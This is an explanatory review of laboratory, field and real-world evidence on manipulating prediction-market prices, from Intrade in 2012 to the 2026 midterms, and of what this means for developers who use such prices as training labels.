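Predictions of how much of a price distortion later trading reverses differ between economic models because they depend on assumptions about how traders react. Experiments measure that reaction. In an ordinary market, nobody knows what the price would have been without a suspicious trade. In a laboratory, researchers set the contract's true value and can compare the price with it. In a field experiment, they randomly choose which markets to disturb and compare them with the rest.

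### Laboratory markets that withstood manipulation

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) had participants trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew another, so their combined information identified the right one. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, report that the other traders knew the manipulators would push the price up and allowed for it, and that the manipulation failed. This fits Hanson and Oprea's theory, in which traders subtract the average push in advance. But Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, point out that prices in such single-asset markets did not fully reflect the traders' information even without manipulators,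 so there was less accuracy to lose.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who could not trade and had only the market to guide their forecasts. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader saw a private signal that was right two times in three. Some traders earned a bonus that depended on how many observers predicted a target value, which the experimenters chose without regard to the asset's true value. These traders tried to move the price, but according to Deck and colleagues, they did not reduce the information in prices or the accuracy of the observers' forecasts.

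In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses, but several of them shared the benefit of successfully moving the price. Each therefore had a reason to let the others take the losses.

In 2010, Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz tested manipulation with a robot trader that bought early and sold late whether or not it made money. The robot raised average prices only when the asset's value was low and some human traders knew that value exactly. Even then, it had no significant effect on the last price of the session. The robot made a profit on average, while the human traders lost money.

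### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favor the manipulator. Eight traders bought and sold an asset worth 0 or 100, again with private signals that were right two times in three. Each signal for 100 doubles the odds that the asset is worth 100, and each signal for 0 halves them, so six signals for 100 and two for 0 give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. The manipulator knew the true value and had 1,200 units of currency, a third of all the money in the market, while each trader had 300. A group of forecasters watched the trading and staked money on the outcome. The manipulator earned more when the forecasters staked more on the wrong answer, and lost nothing personally from bad trades.

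Without manipulators, the average price in each three-minute trading period had a correlation of 0.69 with the probability that the pooled signals implied. The correlation was 0.59 in a second session without manipulators, where the traders had as much cash in total as the manipulated market would have. With manipulators, it was 0.02. Forecasters in the manipulated market did no better than guessing, and those without earlier experience tended to bet on the wrong answer.

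The manipulators mostly removed information from the price and seldom made it strongly indicate the wrong answer. When a manipulator was active, the price averaged 59 if the asset was worth 100 and 55 if it was worth nothing. Without one, the averages were 71 and 61. A model trained on the manipulated prices would mainly learn to give noncommittal answers.

Despite the manipulation, the balance between outstanding offers to buy and to sell remained informative, and the most successful forecasters relied on it. It did so because the manipulators often accepted other people's offers, so they took part in 57 percent of trades but made only 22 percent of the offers. A developer who records only the last price would lose the information in this balance. The balance may stop being informative if a manipulator knows that others are watching the offers, a possibility that Deck and colleagues raise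 but did not test.

The experiment was small, with only one session per condition, so the same eight traders produced all 20 prices behind each correlation. Even if one treats the 20 periods as independent, the difference between 0.59 and 0.02 falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level in a standard test. The difference between 0.69 and 0.02 is significant at that level.

Several differences in design could explain why this market failed when the earlier ones did not. One person controlled all the manipulator's money, so nobody could leave others to pay for the manipulation. The other traders did not know which way the manipulator wanted to push the price, or whether a manipulator was active. The manipulators knew the answer, and Deck and colleagues recruited them from traders in an earlier session, while the ordinary traders were new. Deck and colleagues changed all of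 this at once, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most. Extra cash alone is an unlikely explanation, because prices were still informative in the session with more cash and no manipulator.

Willingness to lose money may have mattered less than it seems. The manipulators profited from trading in almost 70 percent of the periods in which they were active, because they knew the asset's value. They could presumably have earned more by trading openly on that knowledge, so manipulation reduced their profit but usually didn't lose them money. An insider who wants to mislead the public could be in the same position.

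### Accurate prices that people distrusted

Choo and colleagues built a market that worked almost perfectly without manipulators, then studied how people used it when they suspected manipulation. Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers. The traders exchanged three assets, one for each possible state of an imaginary world, and their combined information revealed the true state. The managers saw the prices of all trades and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 units if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it didn't, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo. Voting for a policy was therefore worthwhile on average only if it had at least a 62.5 percent chance of being right.

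In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 units if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

| Manipulators | Did everyone know? | Highest price matched the true state | Votes for the right policy | Votes for the manipulators' policy |
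|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Yes | 93% | 88% | 4% |
| Absent | No | 95% | 71% | 7% |
| Present | Yes | 75% | 53% | 26% |
| Present | No | 68% | 47% | 21% |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. The highest price was right as often as before, and a manager who always followed it would have earned 374 units per round on average. The managers' actual votes were worth 237, or 37 percent less, because distrust led many to choose the safe status quo and some to vote against the market.

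When manipulators were present, the managers did worse than if they had ignored the market and always taken the 100 units. Yet following the highest price would have earned them about 200 units when everyone knew about the manipulators and about 140 when they did not. The highest price was right in 25 of the 28 manipulated markets where it was at least four times the second highest. A developer could therefore give more weight to prices that clearly favor one answer, but the model would then have less guidance on close questions.

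### Markets that guide a decision

A conditional market forecasts what will happen if someone makes a certain decision. If they decide otherwise, the organizer refunds all trades. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, explain how this can make manipulation profitable even for traders who don't care about the decision. Suppose a manager will hire whichever of two programmers has the higher market price for finishing a project on time. The price is 60 cents for the first and 80 for the second, and a trader believes the right prices are 70 and 80. The trader can profit only by buying the first contract, and only if the manager hires the first programmer. So the trader pushes the second price below 70. The manager then hires the weaker programmer, and the organizer refunds the trades that lowered the second price.

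Teschner and colleagues tested this online with two urns, each holding 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. Participants knew the numbers and traded with an automated market maker on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn. In one version, a computer drew from the urn with the higher price. In others, it chose an urn at random or drew from both, which removed the reason to manipulate prices.

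The first experiment had 398 participants, each trading alone. In rounds where manipulation could pay, linking the draw to the price raised the combined error of the two prices by about 6 points, from about 33 when the computer drew from both urns. Across all rounds, the urn with fewer black balls ended with the higher price 22 percent of the time when the draw was linked to the price, compared with 17 percent when the computer drew from both. The harm was modest, although manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading on average. Many people seem to push a price toward what they believe even when they could earn more by manipulating it.

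In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. Teschner and colleagues found no significant manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates it. The data are too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion. The estimated effect on the combined error was −0.6 points, with a 95 percent margin of about 10 points either way, so the effect could be as large as in the first experiment. The participants also had no outside interest in the decision. Teschner and colleagues mention another experiment, run by two of them, in which traders had such an interest and manipulated the markets.

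They also describe a real case from the American Civics Exchange, which ran markets on political outcomes and awarded prizes according to prices at a monthly deadline. In the first month, traders pushed prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then kept the closing day but chose the time at random and did not announce it. A developer who samples prices on a schedule could protect the samples in the same way with very little effort.

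### Early field experiments

Traders in laboratory experiments typically have only a few minutes to trade a made-up asset. Colin Camerer tested a real betting market in 1998 by placing bets on randomly chosen racehorses. Racetracks pool all the bets and set each horse's odds by its share of the pool, so a large bet on a horse immediately shortens its odds. Camerer canceled his bets after about 12 minutes, and Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect of the bets seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

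Canceling a bet takes its money out of the pool and so removes its direct effect on the odds. The result therefore mainly shows that too few other bettors followed Camerer to keep the odds down. It does not show whether they would have corrected the odds if his bet had stayed in place. Rasooly and Rozzi add that because races are frequent, bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be, and in their model such agreement makes a market hard to move.

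Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election, run by the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange. As quoted by Deck and colleagues, they concluded from these bets and from historical attempts at manipulation that prices moved measurably at first, then soon returned close to where they had been. Fifteen bets can reveal a large, lasting effect, but not reliably a small one, because ordinary news also moves prices. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that they would need 849 separate markets for a 90 percent chance of detecting a three-point gap after a week.

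### Random pushes on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment on Manifold, a site where users create most of the markets and decide how they resolve. It had about 10,000 active users, who traded in mana, a currency sold at 100 mana per dollar. Users could not turn mana back into dollars but could donate it to charity at the same rate. Despite the weak financial incentive, Manifold's prices have been well calibrated. Events priced near 40 percent, for example, have happened about 40 percent of the time. Automated traders that look for mispriced contracts do much of the trading.

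Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first, they bought yes shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In the second, they bought no shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They moved the price only once in each treated market and did not trade again to hold it there. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days. The final sample of 817 markets covered politics, wars, sports and the economy, and many of the questions were about AI progress.

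The pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the first two groups. After a week, other traders had undone only about a quarter of the change, leaving a gap of about 7.5 points. The gap was 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Recovery was fastest in the first week, as the researchers' model had predicted.

The later figures are less certain because other news had more time to move prices. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 6.6 to 8.4 points after a week and from 2.9 to 8.2 after 60 days. Some of the initial price change almost certainly remained after 60 days, but the share could have been anywhere from less than a third to more than four fifths. Rasooly and Rozzi had planned to stop at 30 days and added the 60-day reading after seeing how strong the results were. Forty-six markets had resolved by day 60, and the gap in the remaining 771 was 5.9 points.

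The gap compares upward with downward pushes, so the average effect on a single market is half as large. A five-point push left a price about 3.7 points off after a week and 2.8 points off after 60 days. After a week, upward pushes had left prices about 4.4 points above those in the untouched markets, and downward pushes had left them about 3.1 points below. The difference in size between the two effects is small enough to be chance.

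The result contradicts the common view that other traders quickly reverse any attempt at manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes lasted partly because they were small. A move from 50 to 55 percent looks like ordinary disagreement, while a jump to 90 would invite traders to bet against it. They think a real manipulator could do better by trading repeatedly and varying the size of the orders.

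### Which markets recovered

Rasooly and Rozzi also compared different kinds of markets after one week. Metaculus, in the first row of the table below, is a forecasting site with its own probability estimates, so traders who checked it had less reason to rely on Manifold's price. The last column gives the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were alike.

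| Market characteristic | Share of push undone: yes or above median | Share of push undone: no or below median | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |

Rasooly and Rozzi registered the five comparisons in advance, and all five differences are in the direction their model predicts. However, only the difference for recent trading is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and it would not remain significant after a correction for five tests. The Metaculus comparison relies on about 76 markets that had a counterpart on that site. Rasooly and Rozzi also caution that they did not assign these characteristics at random. Questions that appear on Metaculus, for example, may attract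 better-informed traders for other reasons.

The gap between 51 and 19 percent suggests that much of the push persisted because in many markets nobody came along to correct the price. When Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bet, the average market had 27 traders and about $19 of total trading, with about 25 cents of trading in the previous day. But inattention can't fully explain the persistence, because about half of the push remained after a week even in markets where people had traded the day before the bet. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, trading undid 37 percent of the push.

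These markets are very small, partly because the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by five points. They also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, which might have been even easier to manipulate. All the evidence comes from one site with an unusual group of users, many of them interested in forecasting as a hobby.

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the largest markets, and the result is hard to predict. On Manifold, prices recovered faster in markets with more traders and more activity. But in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push of a given size would last longer in a very valuable market, because reversing it would take more money and risk than most traders would accept. They also suspect that other traders would take an expensive order more seriously as a sign of inside information. Even if this is right, large markets could still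 be harder to manipulate, because the push itself would cost far more.

### The same test with redeemable currency

One objection is that people trading for charity and reputation may not bother to correct a five-point error. Rasooly and Rozzi could test this after Manifold introduced a currency called Sweepcash in late 2024. Users could exchange Sweepcash for dollars at close to one to one, with a 5 percent withdrawal fee. The site and its pricing formula stayed almost the same.

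The researchers pushed 110 Sweepcash markets up or down at random, this time by four points instead of five. Their working paper was already circulating, and they worried that repeated five-point moves would reveal the experiment. There were too few markets to leave some untouched. The pushes cost $1,729.20 in total, an average of $15.72 each.

Prices in the two groups began 8 points apart, and the gap narrowed substantially but remained open on each of the six days with complete data. Manifold discontinued Sweepcash in February 2025, before the researchers had collected a seventh day of prices for every market. Recovery looked faster than in the main experiment, but this may be because the Sweepcash markets were more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, other traders undid 43 percent of the push with Sweepcash and 51 percent with mana, but with so few markets that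 difference means little. The follow-up makes it unlikely that the weak incentives of mana explain the main result, but it did not measure whether the effect lasts beyond a week.

### Thin markets as training labels

A developer who wants thousands of price labels will probably have to use many markets like these, because large markets cover relatively few questions. Distorting them can cost little. In the Manifold experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in about 545 markets and spent no more than $2 on each, or at most about $1,100 in total, not counting any later payouts from the shares. At the average Sweepcash price, pushing 1,000 markets by four points would cost about $16,000.

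The experimental pushes went in random directions, so they would largely have canceled out in training. If a manipulator instead pushed every question about one company up by five points and the developer collected the prices a week later, the labels on that topic would be about 3.7 points too high on average. This bias is modest for a single question, but it could matter if the developer uses the model to compare the company with its competitors, or if the manipulator returns every few days to push the prices back up.

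Common precautions against short-lived manipulation would not help much. On Manifold, a seven-day average starting when the price was moved would have kept at least about three quarters of the change, and waiting two months before collecting the price would have removed less than half of it. Random sampling times protect against trades made just before a deadline, but not against trades that still affect the price weeks later.

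Selecting better markets is more promising. A developer could require recent trading and a large number of traders, or compare the price with an independent forecast. Levy applied a strict version of the trading requirement by training on the most heavily traded Polymarket questions. Requiring an independent forecast would discard most of the data, because only 9 percent of the Manifold questions also appeared on Metaculus. The timing of the activity measure also matters. Rasooly and Rozzi measured recent trading before they placed their own bets, but a developer who measured it afterward would count the manipulator's order as a sign of a healthy market.

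With the full trading history, a developer could look for prices that depend on one account's order, then use the price from before that order or give the label less weight. This filter would also discard real news from insiders, so how strict it should be depends on how common manipulation is. If manipulation is rare, a strict filter could reduce the model's accuracy more than the manipulators would, much as the managers in Choo and colleagues' experiment lost money by distrusting prices that nobody had manipulated.

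## Large traders in real political markets

The researchers who pushed prices at random on Manifold spent very little and moved each price only once. A rich person who cares about an election can spend millions and keep spending until the polls close. Trading records, which sometimes identify each account by a number, let researchers follow such a person's trades and the price over the same period. But researchers can't tell from these records what the price would have been without that person.

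People have suspected manipulation for nearly as long as election odds have been published. In 1916, when the New York betting market favored Charles Evans Hughes over Woodrow Wilson, Democrats complained that it was rigged, according to *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on election markets. Rhode and Strumpf, who placed the test bets in Iowa in 2000, also found that attempts to move the odds in these early US markets mostly failed.

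In 1999, the local headquarters of the Free Democratic Party in Berlin emailed members, asking them to buy the party's contracts in a market on vote shares during the last days of the campaign. The party stood at 4.23 percent, just under the 5 percent it needed to win seats. The headquarters wrote that a large newspaper was publishing the market's prices daily and that many citizens read them as poll results. It added that members were all convinced of the party's success anyway. A member who followed this advice could have been manipulating the price and betting on a sincere belief with the same purchase.

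### One trader on Intrade in 2012

*Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) gives the most detailed description of a large political trader. It analyzes every transaction in the 2012 US presidential election market on Intrade, an online exchange that stopped trading in 2013. Over two years, 6,300 accounts traded almost 13 million contracts. Each contract paid $10 if the named candidate won, and Intrade quoted prices as a percentage of that sum, so a price of 30 meant $3.

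One account, which Rothschild and Sethi call Trader B, bought contracts on Mitt Romney and sold contracts on Barack Obama until it had almost $6.9 million at stake. Obama won, and the trader lost all of it. The next-largest loss in the market was about $150,000. Trader B made more than a third of all bets on Romney to win and about a fifth of all bets on Obama to lose. These bets made up about a quarter of the money staked on Romney's side over the campaign, and a third in the last two weeks.

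Almost three quarters of Trader B's volume came from standing orders, which a trader posts and leaves open until someone accepts them. On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade's list of open orders included bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices from 28 to 30, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Someone who had just seen bad news for Romney could sell to the standing bid at 30 and had no reason to accept less. The price could fall only after sellers had used up the whole block. The offers on Obama put a ceiling on his price in the same way.

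The trader needed both blocks because only one candidate could win. If Romney had stayed at 30 while Obama rose to 80, other traders could have sold one contract of each for $11 in total and never owed more than $10. They would have kept selling until Trader B's bids for Romney ran out.

Intrade made traders deposit their worst possible loss, so the orders tied up about $200,000. To break through the ceiling at 7:30 that evening, opponents would have had to buy more than 15,000 Obama contracts at about $7 each. They would have needed over $100,000 already on the exchange, because nobody could transfer money there at short notice. Trader B spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes to hold the prices in place.

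Meanwhile, on Betfair, a larger exchange with almost identical contracts, Obama's price moved freely with the news and mostly rose. At about 9 p.m. Eastern Time, as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, Trader B pulled out, and Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to the Betfair level. About an hour later, the trader returned with bids for Romney at a much lower price, and the price gap between the exchanges reopened. The strongest evidence that these orders were holding the Intrade price is that the gap closed when the trader left and reopened when the trader came back.

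The cost depends on what Romney's chances were by then. If they had fallen to 10 percent, for example, a bet at 30 lost two thirds of its value on average, and the 90 minutes of trading cost about $250,000. Rothschild and Sethi say that a prime-time television commercial would have cost more than manipulating this highly visible market.

### How much of the gap one trader caused

For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price was 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair than on Intrade. Betfair's price is the closest indication of what the market would have looked like without Trader B, but one can't attribute the whole difference to the trader. To profit from the price difference, someone had to keep deposits on both exchanges, one in dollars and one in pounds, and Betfair took 2 to 5 percent of winnings. These obstacles make Betfair a better comparison, since Trader B's effect on Intrade's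 price would have spread little to Betfair. They also mean that the two prices could have differed without any manipulation.

Sethi's view changed as he saw more data. On his blog the day after the election, he told a reader who suspected long-running manipulation that he had seen no sign of it until the day before the vote. He said trading costs probably explained the earlier gap. In their later paper, he and Rothschild report that the same lopsided orders had appeared at other busy moments, such as during Hurricane Sandy. They conclude that one trader may have sustained a modest distortion for several days and a larger one for the last few hours.

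Ordinary purchases had much less lasting effect. *When Predictions Become News* reports that a large order on October 23 lifted Romney's price from just under 41 to almost 49, but the price soon fell back. Sethi blamed a late spike in Romney's price, perhaps this one, on naive traders who had heard that Donald Trump was about to make a game-changing announcement. He argued that a manipulator who wanted a lasting effect would post large standing orders in both contracts. Other traders can push the price back down right after a burst of buying, but to move it past a standing order they need enough money to exhaust that order.

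A developer who sampled Intrade that evening would have recorded a false price even by averaging prices over several hours. Comparing exchanges would have worked better. Rothschild found that forecasts based on average prices from several exchanges, corrected for known betting biases, were especially accurate in 2012.

### What Trader B might have wanted

Rothschild and Sethi consider several innocent explanations. Trader B was not exploiting the price gap between Intrade and Betfair, because that would have meant betting on Obama at Intrade's lower price. A simple bet on Romney also seems unlikely, since Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair. But Rothschild and Sethi can't rule out a simple bet, because Betfair was inconvenient, especially for Americans.

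The trader could also have been hedging, using the bets to offset possible losses on another investment. In 2004, stock prices had risen and fallen with George W. Bush's chances, so an investor who stood to lose from a rising market could have hedged by betting on the Republican. That relationship no longer held in 2012. When Obama's price dropped from about 71 to 65 around his poor first debate, stock futures fell slightly instead of rising, and they rose modestly on election night. A hedge against the whole stock market would therefore have failed, though one against a narrower group of shares might have worked.

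A political motive fits the trades better. A candidate who seems to have a chance may find it easier to raise money, keep volunteers and get supporters to the polls. The 2012 presidential campaign cost more than $2.6 billion, so the $6.9 million loss was small by comparison. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the trader achieved any such goal.

Sethi found it most persuasive that the orders stayed open for hours while results came in. An ordinary gambler would have withdrawn them, because anyone with fresher news could accept them at a profit. The day before, someone had accepted an order to sell about 10,000 Obama contracts at slightly above 67, which cost the seller $33,000 when Obama won. One of Sethi's readers suggested that the price broke at 9 p.m. simply because the networks had called Pennsylvania for Obama. Sethi replied that the price broke a few minutes before the call, and that exit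 polls had pointed to the result hours earlier.

This is a good circumstantial case for manipulation, but all the evidence comes from the open orders, the account records or the other exchange. Someone looking only at Intrade's price would have seen a calm market. Sethi noticed the orders at about 3:30 that afternoon, and two people with a combined 184,000 Twitter followers soon passed on his warning. He took this quick exposure as a reason not to worry much about manipulation. It is less reassuring when a developer collects prices automatically, because the price enters the training data without the warning.

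### Traders who never changed sides

One-sided trading records were normal on Intrade, so one alone would not identify a manipulator. Rothschild and Sethi classified the 5,906 accounts that traded Obama or Romney contracts by how consistently their new bets favored one candidate.

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| All new bets on one side | 87% | 32% |
| More than 95% on one side | 2% | 26% |
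| 75–95% on one side | 5% | 11% |
| 62.5–75% on one side | 3% | 9% |
| More evenly split | 3% | 6% |
| Arbitrage, with positions typically closed within ten minutes | 1% | 16% |

Trader B belongs in the second row because a tiny share of the account's new bets favored Obama. A filter for accounts that always bet on the same candidate would have flagged almost nine in ten accounts.

The table also helps explain why the false price lasted. The largest account by volume traded almost four million contracts but never had more than $9,877 at risk. It sold contracts on every candidate whenever their combined price exceeded the payout. This kept the candidates' prices consistent, but the account's profit was the same whether Romney's price was 20 or 30. Only traders willing to bet on Obama could correct the false price. The most profitable of them had about $2.1 million at risk, less than a third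 of Trader B's stake.

Rothschild and Sethi think that news moved the price mainly through committed supporters of each side, who bought more when it favored their candidate. A market like this can respond to news while both sides have money, but it has few neutral traders to correct the price when one side has much more.

### The French trader on Polymarket in 2024

Twelve years later, Sethi suspected another large trader of manipulation. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, write that US election markets in the fall of 2024 put Trump's chances 5 to 10 points above the leading poll-based models. Very large bets were driving up his price on Polymarket. The Wall Street Journal reported that some observers thought the bettor was a gambler hoping for a big payday, while others suspected an influence campaign. Sethi told the Journal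 that manipulation was the likely cause. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. The trader was a French investor who had commissioned private polls and, as far as anyone can tell, wanted to make a profit.

The two cases look alike from the price alone. In each, one rich person bought a Republican candidate's contracts, and the price was higher than another respected forecast. The results don't distinguish the cases either, even though Romney lost and Trump won, because a single election can't show whether the right price was 50 or 60. If Trump had lost, many people would probably still think of the French trader as a failed manipulator.

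Information from outside the price distinguished the two cases. In 2012, this was the standing orders, the better odds on Betfair and the timing of the withdrawal. In 2024, it was the trader's name and his polls. A developer who discarded Polymarket's prices that October as manipulated would have lost the results of expensive private research, the kind of information prediction markets exist to collect. Keeping the prices would have meant training a model partly on polling that few other people could check. Prices can also be inaccurate when traders are sincere. Rothschild and Sethi point out that prices lean toward the beliefs of the people with the most money, who may not know the most.

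The size of the French trader's effect is also uncertain. Other exchanges gave Trump a higher chance of winning than the poll models did, which suggests that the trader was not the only cause. But people who buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one would have spread part of his effect to those exchanges. Agreement between exchanges is therefore weaker evidence about any one trader's effect when it is easier to trade across them.

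A similar suspicion, this time about inside information, arose after the 2026 midterm elections, when a New York Times story raised questions about one Polymarket user's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, reported that the user's wider trading history suggested other explanations. Reporters could check that history because Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain under the address of each user's wallet, the digital account that holds their money. Kalshi publishes no such identifiers.

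### A bet on another market's price

Some traders want to move a price because another contract pays out on it. In September 2024, Polymarket ran a short-term market on whether the price in its main presidential market would reach a certain level on September 6. Protos reported in *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* that other users accused wealthy traders of placing huge orders in the main market that day to win a $4 million pot in the smaller one. The users shared screenshots of large sell orders and sharp price swings.

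If that was the plan, it failed, because Trump kept his lead in the main market through the day. The largest trader's profile showed a loss of about $52,000, less than 2 percent of the $2.9 million in the wallet. Nobody proved what the traders intended, and someone betting on their own view of the election could have placed the same orders.

Still, the design rewarded manipulation. The main market had far more money in it, but a trader needed to move its price only briefly, and by only a few points when the race was close. The trader also didn't have to interfere with the official decision on who won, because the price itself settled the side bet. The same problem arises when a developer uses a price as a training label. The price at the moment the developer records it affects the training, but the traders who might correct it have no special reason to care about that moment, because they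 earn money by being right about the election.

*When Predictions Become News* calculates from open orders that moving JD Vance's price in Kalshi's 2028 presidential market from 30 to 33 cents would have taken a little over $30,000. The buyer would keep the contracts, however, and if 30 cents was the right price, would have overpaid by at most three cents on each, for an expected loss of at most about $2,800. The essay's author, who discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi, presumes that other traders would instantly push the price back down.

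### Thin markets in the 2026 midterms

Presidential races attract far more money than anything else in politics. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) put trading on the 2026 elections at $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Traders had already put $3.1 billion into the 2028 presidential race. Races for Congress drew $1.9 billion of the 2026 total, spread very unevenly among them.

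The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a briefing from a research and advocacy group, covers 7,466 congressional markets on Kalshi and on Polymarket's two exchanges up to August 10. On Kalshi, 95 percent of the money was in 50 of the 470 races. The briefing states that 87 percent of markets had less than $10,000 of trading, while the group's press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), uses the same figure for markets that were either that small or larger but held by very few traders. Either way, the great majority of markets were easy to disturb. In 69 percent of the markets under $10,000 that had open orders, $100 was enough to move the price by five cents or more.

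At that rate, someone could push 1,000 of these markets by at least five cents each for no more than $100,000. Some of the prices would soon recover and others might not, as in the random pushes on Manifold. August was also early in the season. Congressional bets totaled $133 million by then, according to the briefing, a small fraction of the final total even allowing for different ways of counting. A developer who collected prices in August would have recorded many of them before most of the money was bet.

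The concentration of trading is harder to interpret. On Polymarket, ten wallets accounted for 17 percent of the volume in congressional markets, and the top 1 percent of wallets accounted for 68 percent, compared with 83 percent in 2024. The group argues that a handful of bettors are setting the odds, which is possible, but volume doesn't measure influence over the price. The busiest account on Intrade had almost no stake in who won. Polymarket's ten largest wallets bet on 426 of the 470 races, which looks more like automated trading across the whole site than ten people backing favorite candidates. But one person can own several wallets, so control could be more concentrated than these figures show.

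After the vote, the group found that the top 1 percent of Polymarket accounts had taken 91 percent of the profits on the midterms, about $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. If these accounts were also the biggest traders, they mostly pushed prices in the right direction, at least on the races where they bet most. But ranking accounts by profit favors traders who turned out to be right, so it would miss a manipulator who lost $5,000 on an obscure House race.

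### A million dollars in Los Angeles

Kalshi has its own evidence that large trades have little effect. The company studied a market on the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary in which one trader bet more than $1 million on the candidate Spencer Pratt. It said the bet moved the odds for only nine seconds, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*.

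This is much faster than anything in the Manifold experiment, and plausible for a popular market where automated traders watch every order. But Kalshi has an obvious interest in the result and chose which trade to publicize. The claim also covers only one burst of buying, the kind of trade that failed to keep Romney's price up in October 2012. A trader could instead have used the same million to place standing orders and waited.

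Quick recovery also doesn't mean that the price returned to the right level. A market can reverse a large trade within seconds and still be badly wrong if the traders who reverse it share the same mistake. On Kalshi, Pratt's chance of reaching the runoff fell from 82 percent to 23 percent during the vote count. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reports that influencers cited the changing odds as evidence of election fraud, some in posts the exchanges had sponsored.

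In August 2026, fake polls raised fears of manipulation. A made-up company called Median Strategies released them for the Los Angeles mayor's race and for elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. News outlets reported them as real, and Mayor Karen Bass shared the one that favored her. Many people assumed that their creator had bet on the races beforehand and planned to sell once the odds moved. The 21-year-old who made the polls called them a social experiment and denied placing any bets. People with access to the records told NPR that he had a Kalshi account but hadn't traded on those races, and that he didn't appear to have a Polymarket account. The evidence about Polymarket is weaker because people can trade anonymously on its main site.

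Kalshi said that its markets barely reacted to the polls, and presented this as proof that they filter out misinformation. That may be right, but traders may also have ignored the Los Angeles poll because it favored an incumbent they already expected to win. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, argued instead that the affair showed how easily someone could spread false news and profit from the odds. He pointed out that nearly all known cases of manipulation come from the companies' own policing, which could be selective. In October, Polymarket said that it had investigated "dozens" of bets on the midterms, and it had referred at least two cases to the federal regulator, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). These counts can't show how common manipulation is, because they exclude cases that nobody detected.

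### Fake volume

Developers who want to avoid thin markets can select questions by trading volume, as Levy did. But traders can fake volume by wash trading, or buying from themselves, often through a second account. The exchange records a sale even though their holdings don't change. Someone who passes $1,000 back and forth 90 times adds $90,000 to a market's volume and loses little beyond fees.

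Estimates of how common wash trading is depend on what researchers count. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets. It counted only trades in which a wallet dealt with itself, or in which two wallets quickly reversed roles. In the median market, these made up 0.97 percent of trading. The share was 4.5 percent or less in nine markets out of ten, and the highest was 22.2 percent. These figures are minimums, because the method misses groups of wallets that pass contracts around a longer loop.

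The analytics firm Solidus Labs found patterns consistent with self-trading in about 15 percent of the volume in some Polymarket political markets between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's Top 1% Wallets Pocket Half Of $16M Politics Gains, Research Shows*. To catch longer trading loops, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) examine the whole network of who trades with whom in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*. They warn that some wash trading resembles lawful strategies such as automated market making, and Fortune (2025) reported that they regard their results as estimates, not definitive findings. The best current evidence therefore supports a low share of wash trading in the typical market and a much higher share in some, but it doesn't provide a reliable total.

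Real trades can inflate volume too. More than $600 million of trading in Polymarket's election contracts took place after the races ended, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). Such trades add nothing to a forecast, but they make a market look busier to anyone who later checks its total volume.

Wash trading can help a manipulated market pass a developer's volume filter, even if it doesn't move the price. It can also set the last recorded price when the gap between the best bid and the best offer is wide. For example, if the highest bid is 20 cents and the lowest offer is 40, someone with two accounts can sell to themselves at 39 and make that the latest price, at almost no cost.

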